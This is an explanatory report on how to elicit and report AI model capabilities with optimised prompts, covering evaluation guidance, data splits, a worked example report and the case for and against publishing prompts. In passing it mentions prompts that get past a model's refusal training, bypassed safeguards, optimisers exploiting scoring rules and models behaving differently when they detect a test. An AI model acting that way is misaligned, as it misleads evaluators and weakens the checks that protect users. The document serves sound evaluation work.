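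Giving each model the same number of rollouts makes the effort more equal but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If testers report validation scores, selection bias can distort the results even when every search is identical. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and another 95%, whatever the prompt. With 32 independent candidates and 50 items, the first model's best score will be about 13 points too high. The second model's score can rise by at most 5 points, to 100%, so the measured gap will shrink by at least 8 points even though the true gap is unchanged. Fresh test items remove this distortion, but they can't correct for a search that worked better on one model than on another.

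Comparing models on a shared prompt shows how well each does with a given instruction, which matters to people who will write one plain request and use whatever comes back. Tuning the prompt separately for each model shows how well each can do after a stated amount of search. That is more useful to a company choosing a model to build on, as Sadjoli and colleagues argue, and to an evaluator who wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model.

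Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend testing each model with many reasonable prompts and reporting the whole range of scores. The range shows how well a model is likely to perform for a user who hasn't tuned the prompt, and how much that depends on wording. This approach reduces the influence of any one prompt without a separate search for each model, but the best of 40 ordinary prompts may still score well below one that an optimiser could find.

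## How to report an elicitation result

To interpret a score from a tuned prompt, readers need to know how much searching went into finding the prompt. Two testers might both report 70% for a model when one tried a single prompt and the other tried a thousand. The first tester's result would leave much more room for improvement.

### What the main guidance requires

The most detailed advice on tuning prompts comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network had completed this guidance by the time its members met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance lists "LLM-based prompt optimisation" as an alternative to revising prompts by hand. Whichever method evaluators use, they should record each change, why they made it and how it affected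 the results, including settings they later discarded.

The Network built on AI 800-2, a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March.

After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is for companies that develop these models, covers model evaluations in Appendix 3 of its safety chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of that chapter.

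| Guidance | Status | What it says about prompts | Other requirements for elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Complete, July 2026 | Names automatic prompt optimisation | Separate data for tuning and final scores; a record of every setting tried |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Public draft, January 2026 | Calls elicitation as a whole "performance optimisation" | Sections on choosing, running and reporting benchmarks |
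| UK AISI protocol | In use at the institute | Try all prompting techniques that could help, such as step-by-step reasoning | A baseline, a pilot study and a report of negative results |
| METR guidelines | Working draft, March 2024 | Lists prompting among the ways to enhance a model, but not automatic search | Repair of easily fixed failures; a safety margin |
| STREAM | Version 1, 2025 | Includes prompts only under elicitation techniques in general | Exact model version, active safeguards, uncertainty and number of runs |
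| EU code, Appendix 3 | Final, July 2025 | Gives prompt engineering as an example | State-of-the-art methods that match what likely misusers could do |

The summary of the EU requirement comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). According to the Network's guidance, Appendix 3 also requires evaluations to be reproducible.

These documents have different purposes, so an evaluator may need more than one of them. The EU code sets a standard for how hard to search, while STREAM only covers what to disclose. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM doesn't assess the quality of the underlying tests. A report could therefore meet every STREAM criterion after a careless search, although readers would be able to see the carelessness from what it disclosed.

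The Network's guidance applies mainly to tests that a program can grade. It leaves out tests of propensity and most of the problems specific to testing agents, which its members plan to cover next.

### Dividing the items into three sets

The Network's split has an exploratory set of two to five items, a tuning set with 70–80% of the items and an evaluation set with the rest. Evaluators read the exploratory items and the model's answers to them, which helps them notice misunderstandings before they run a large search. They then use the tuning set to revise the prompt and other settings, and don't look at the evaluation set until they finish.

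The guidance also suggests using the exploratory set to check whether a provider is serving the model properly, by comparing the results with published scores. A check on five items can reveal only large faults. A properly served model that answers 80% of items correctly would get three or fewer of the five right in 26% of checks.

The Network's caveat that the number of items matters more than the percentages applies to the evaluation set too, as the margin of error for a model with 70% accuracy shows:

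| Items in the benchmark | Exploratory | Tuning | Evaluation | 95% margin of error on the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 74 | 22 | ±19 points |
| 500 | 5 | 370 | 125 | ±8 points |
| 5,000 | 5 | 3,745 | 1,250 | ±2.5 points |

With 100 items, the final score is almost useless for measuring a gain of a few points. With 5,000, the search probably doesn't need 3,745 items, since GEPA did well with 16 validation items in Hu and Tang's experiments.

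For a benchmark of a few hundred items, it therefore often makes sense to put more of them in the evaluation set than the Network suggests. An evaluator with 500 items could use 200 for tuning and 295 for the final score, which would reduce the margin of error from 8 points to about 5. The guidance allows this, as long as evaluators document how and why they allocated the items.

### Fixing some failures and allowing for the rest

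METR's guidelines address the problem that a tester can't afford to try everything an attacker might try later. The tester first gives the model reasonable tools and training in following instructions, and then sorts the remaining failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or doesn't know today's date | Fixes it, even if it first appears in the final test |
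| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either fixes it in the final test, or tries to fix it on development tasks and then accepts the remaining failures |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Tries to fix it on development tasks, then accepts the remaining failures |

A spurious failure has a fix that works on nearly any task, while the fix for a tradeoff may cause problems elsewhere. The tester keeps working on the development tasks until they have addressed every major type of failure, or until they have addressed the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing.

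Prompt optimisation is well suited to fixing some spurious failures. METR counts a failure as spurious if a tester could fix it by always adding the same text to the prompt, such as an explanation of how the tools work. If the model lacks a fact that matters only for one task, METR counts that as a real failure. A GEPA prompt that accumulates notes on individual tasks therefore does more than fix spurious failures, and its score on those tasks is weak evidence of how the model would do on similar ones.

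Fixing failures in the final test seems to break the Network's rule against tuning on the evaluation set, but the two approaches guard against different errors. The Network wants an accurate score for a fixed configuration, while METR wants to avoid underestimating a dangerous model. METR therefore lets the tester repair a run, or count it as a success when the cause of the failure was trivial. METR acknowledges that this can make the score too high if the tester mistakes a real failure for a spurious one.

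A reviewer can check those judgments by reading the transcripts, since the guidelines require an explanation for each failed run. An automatic optimiser shouldn't have access to the final test, because it would adjust the prompt to correct every failure there, including the real ones. A report can satisfy both approaches by giving the score before and after the repairs.

The tester also adds a safety margin for improvements that other people might find later. METR gathered its evidence for the size of this margin on a separate set of tasks to avoid overfitting. It warned that those tasks might suit GPT-4 agents too well, which would make the margin too large. But it also warned that testers could probably improve agents much more with access to the weights. A margin calculated for agents of that period may not fit current ones.

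Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR doesn't expect them to rule out that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that works. In 2024, trying that many would have taken a lot of manual work. Prompt optimisers can now try 100 prompts automatically, so testers who haven't run an optimiser have a weaker basis for the declaration, especially when their starting prompt is short and their scoring rule is strict about format. Ideally, a second team would check the declaration by trying to raise the score.

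METR estimated that a small, experienced team could complete its elicitation procedure within a month. Outside evaluators often get less time than that, so they may have to report which steps they skipped.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's safety framework lists prompt optimisation among its elicitation methods and ties the amount of elicitation effort to the resources of likely misusers, which is close to the EU requirement. UK AISI also uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of skill, subject knowledge and computing power.

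Which score matters depends on the attacker. Running GEPA requires a set of tasks and a way to score the answers. A novice who wants help with a single attack has neither, so the score from a plain prompt may be the better estimate of what that person could get. A well-funded group could build a test set and run the search. Reporting both the plain-prompt score and the GEPA score serves readers who are worried about either kind of attacker.

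The Future of Life Institute compared disclosures about eight models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the EU requirement. It recorded that Anthropic had varied the computing effort at test time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and reporting pass@5 in some tests on biological and other weapons. Pass@5 is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of five attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass@5 of 83%, so readers would badly misjudge a score if they didn't know which measure the company had used.

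Companies can leave such gaps and still meet their commitments to publish results. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing a model, and Anthropic's promise to publish key information that isn't sensitive. Neither company commits in these passages to reporting how many prompts it tried.

McCaslin and colleagues also found that reports often lack basic details about methods. In one case, when evaluating its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published multiple-choice test into an open-ended one to make the test harder and more realistic. That may well have improved the test, but outsiders can't compare the result with earlier ones unless the report explains the change.

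### A worked report

Here is an example of what a full report could contain, using invented results. The test measures whether a model can find the faulty line in a short program.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Closed model, version of 1 October 2026; model name verified on every response |
| Settings | High reasoning effort, limit of 8,000 output tokens, no tools, one attempt per item |
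| Safeguards | Provider's safety filter on; 6 refusals in the final test with the selected prompt |
| Data | 600 items, allocated at random: 5 exploratory, 195 for tuning (45 training, 150 validation), 400 for the final score |
| Starting prompt | One sentence, printed in full; 66.0% on the validation set |
| Optimiser | GEPA, with the name and version of the optimiser model |
| Search budget | Three searches with different random seeds, up to 2,000 rollouts each |
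| Effort used | 124 edits proposed, 32 of them tested on the whole validation set; 5,994 rollouts |
| Selection rule | Highest validation score across the three searches, chosen in advance |
| Best validation score in each search | 78.0%, 76.7%, 71.3% |
| Final prompt | Printed in full, or held by a named third party |
| Final score | 64.0% with the starting prompt, 71.5% with the selected one |
| Difference | +7.5 points, 95% confidence interval 3.0 to 12.0 |
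| Final scores for the other two searches | 70.0% and 65.8%, measured after the main result |
| Failed attempts | Five solved examples in the prompt, 62.0% on the validation set |

The selected prompt beat the starting one by 12.0 points on the validation set but by only 7.5 on the final items. Selection bias probably inflated the validation gain, so the headline result should be the 7.5-point gain.

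The confidence interval for the difference uses the fact that both prompts answered the same 400 items. Suppose b is the number of items that only the selected prompt got right, c is the number that only the starting prompt got right, and n is the total. The difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If b is 58 and c is 28, the difference is 30/400, or 7.5 points, and the standard error is √(86 − 2.25)/400, or 2.3 points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 3.0 to 12.0 points.

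This paired calculation matters because separate confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. In the worked report, the separate intervals of 59.3% to 68.7% for the starting prompt and 67.1% to 75.9% for the selected one overlap, but the paired interval is well above zero. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It warns that the intervals for two models scoring 83 and 87 on 100 questions overlap, so there may be no reason to think one model is better. This warning is sensible, but when both scores come from the same questions, overlap alone doesn't settle whether one model is better.

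The interval covers the choice of items and the randomness of the answers, but not the variation between searches. The prompts from the three searches scored 71.5%, 70.0% and 65.8% on the final items, so a tester who had run only the third search would have found a gain of less than two points. Three searches are too few to estimate this variation precisely, but reporting all three scores shows that it exists. The headline result still has to come from the prompt with the best validation score, even if another prompt does better on the final items.

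The Network recommends keeping full logs, labelled to show which runs were for debugging, tuning or the final score. The guidance also calls for reading transcripts of failures and anomalies, since a model may have found a loophole in the scoring. STREAM includes tests under alternative conditions, which for an optimised prompt could mean removing parts of it to see whether the gain came from better analysis or a better answer format.

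A report should list safeguards separately because they can make a dangerous ability look absent. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testing only with safeguards active may make a model appear less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses them. In the example, the filter caused 6 refusals. Counting these as successes, as METR's method permits, would raise the score from 71.5% to 73.0%. A test with the filter off would be better evidence, if the provider allows one.

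### Which conclusions the result supports

The invented data support this sentence:

> The 1 October 2026 version of the model located the faulty line in 71.5% of 400 unseen programs, without tools and with the provider's filter on. It used a prompt found by three GEPA searches of up to 2,000 rollouts each. Its score was 7.5 percentage points higher than with the starting prompt (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 12.0).

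The sentence describes one version of a model under one set of conditions. Apart from statistical uncertainty, it gives a lower bound on what the model can do with such programs.

The report's own data contradict the claim that the model cannot find the fault in the 114 programs where the selected prompt failed. The starting prompt succeeded on 28 of them, so at least one of the two prompts worked on 314 programs, or 78.5%. Some of the 28 may have been lucky guesses, but the tester can't assume that all of them were. More attempts, a tool for running the programs, or fine-tuning could add to the total.

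An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release may still need to rule out a dangerous level of ability. STREAM calls for reports to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability of concern. A high score can be enough to rule the capability in, but ruling it out also requires an assumption about how much further elicitation could raise the score.

Suppose the level of concern is 85%. With refusals counted as successes, the score is 73.0% and the upper end of its confidence interval is 77.4%. The tester can rule out that level only by arguing that better elicitation would add less than about 7.6 points, which would be hard to defend when the tester's own search had just added 7.5.

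**"The model tends to find faults in programs."** This is a claim about propensity, but the experiment measured capability. Every prompt told the model to look for a fault, and the search kept the wording that made it succeed most often. Most users who ask a model to explain or extend a program will write nothing like that prompt. The model might mention a fault in only 20% of those conversations, even though it could find one in 71.5% of the programs when given the optimised prompt.

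To measure the tendency, a tester would collect typical requests, leave their wording unchanged and count how often the model points out a fault. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) similarly describes a safety evaluation as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than specific capabilities.

Confusing what a model can do with what it tends to do can also make the model look worse than it is. If a search finds a prompt under which a model writes working malware, the result shows that the model has the ability and that this prompt gets past its training to refuse. It doesn't show that the model writes malware unasked or for ordinary users. Likewise, a low rate of harm under ordinary prompts is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

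Even an accurate propensity measurement may not predict how a model behaves in real use. The Network warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that they may detect this without any sign of it in their output. A page of instructions written by an optimiser could be such a clue.

The score also doesn't measure how much the model would help a person, who might find the fault without it or fail to use its answer. Measuring this "uplift" requires comparing people with and without the model. A separate NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers this and opened for comment in November. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.)

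### Whether to publish the prompt

Other researchers need the final prompt to repeat the test and to check whether the optimiser copied answers into it or exploited the scoring rule. But if the prompt brings out a dangerous ability, publishing it saves attackers the work of searching for it themselves.

The Canadian guidance makes openness the default, with exceptions that depend on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, without details that would help someone misuse the model. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more under suitable controls, and the developer may need everything to fix the problem. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, also proposes three tiers of disclosure for biological tests.

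Under STREAM, a company that leaves sensitive details out of its report would give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. For an optimised prompt, the statement could confirm that the prompt contains no answers, that the tester used the final items only once, and that the third party got a similar score with it. The company could also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short code that anyone who later receives the prompt could use to check that it hasn't been altered.

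Keeping an optimised prompt secret is more useful when the search that found it is hard to repeat. GEPA is public and cheap to run, so price alone won't stop a serious attacker. The attacker would also need tasks like those in the evaluation and a reliable way to score the answers. For dangerous subjects, experts may need months to develop these, which is a reason to protect the dataset and scoring program at least as carefully as the prompt.

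Publishing the prompt can also damage the benchmark even when its subject is harmless. GEPA's prompts often include facts from the tuning items, and these can end up in the training data of later models. The Canadian guidance recommends keeping part of every benchmark private for this reason, and says the private part has to be large because developers could use the published items to generate similar ones for training. A tester publishing an optimised prompt should therefore check how much of the tuning set it reproduces, and keep the final items private so that later models can be tested on them.
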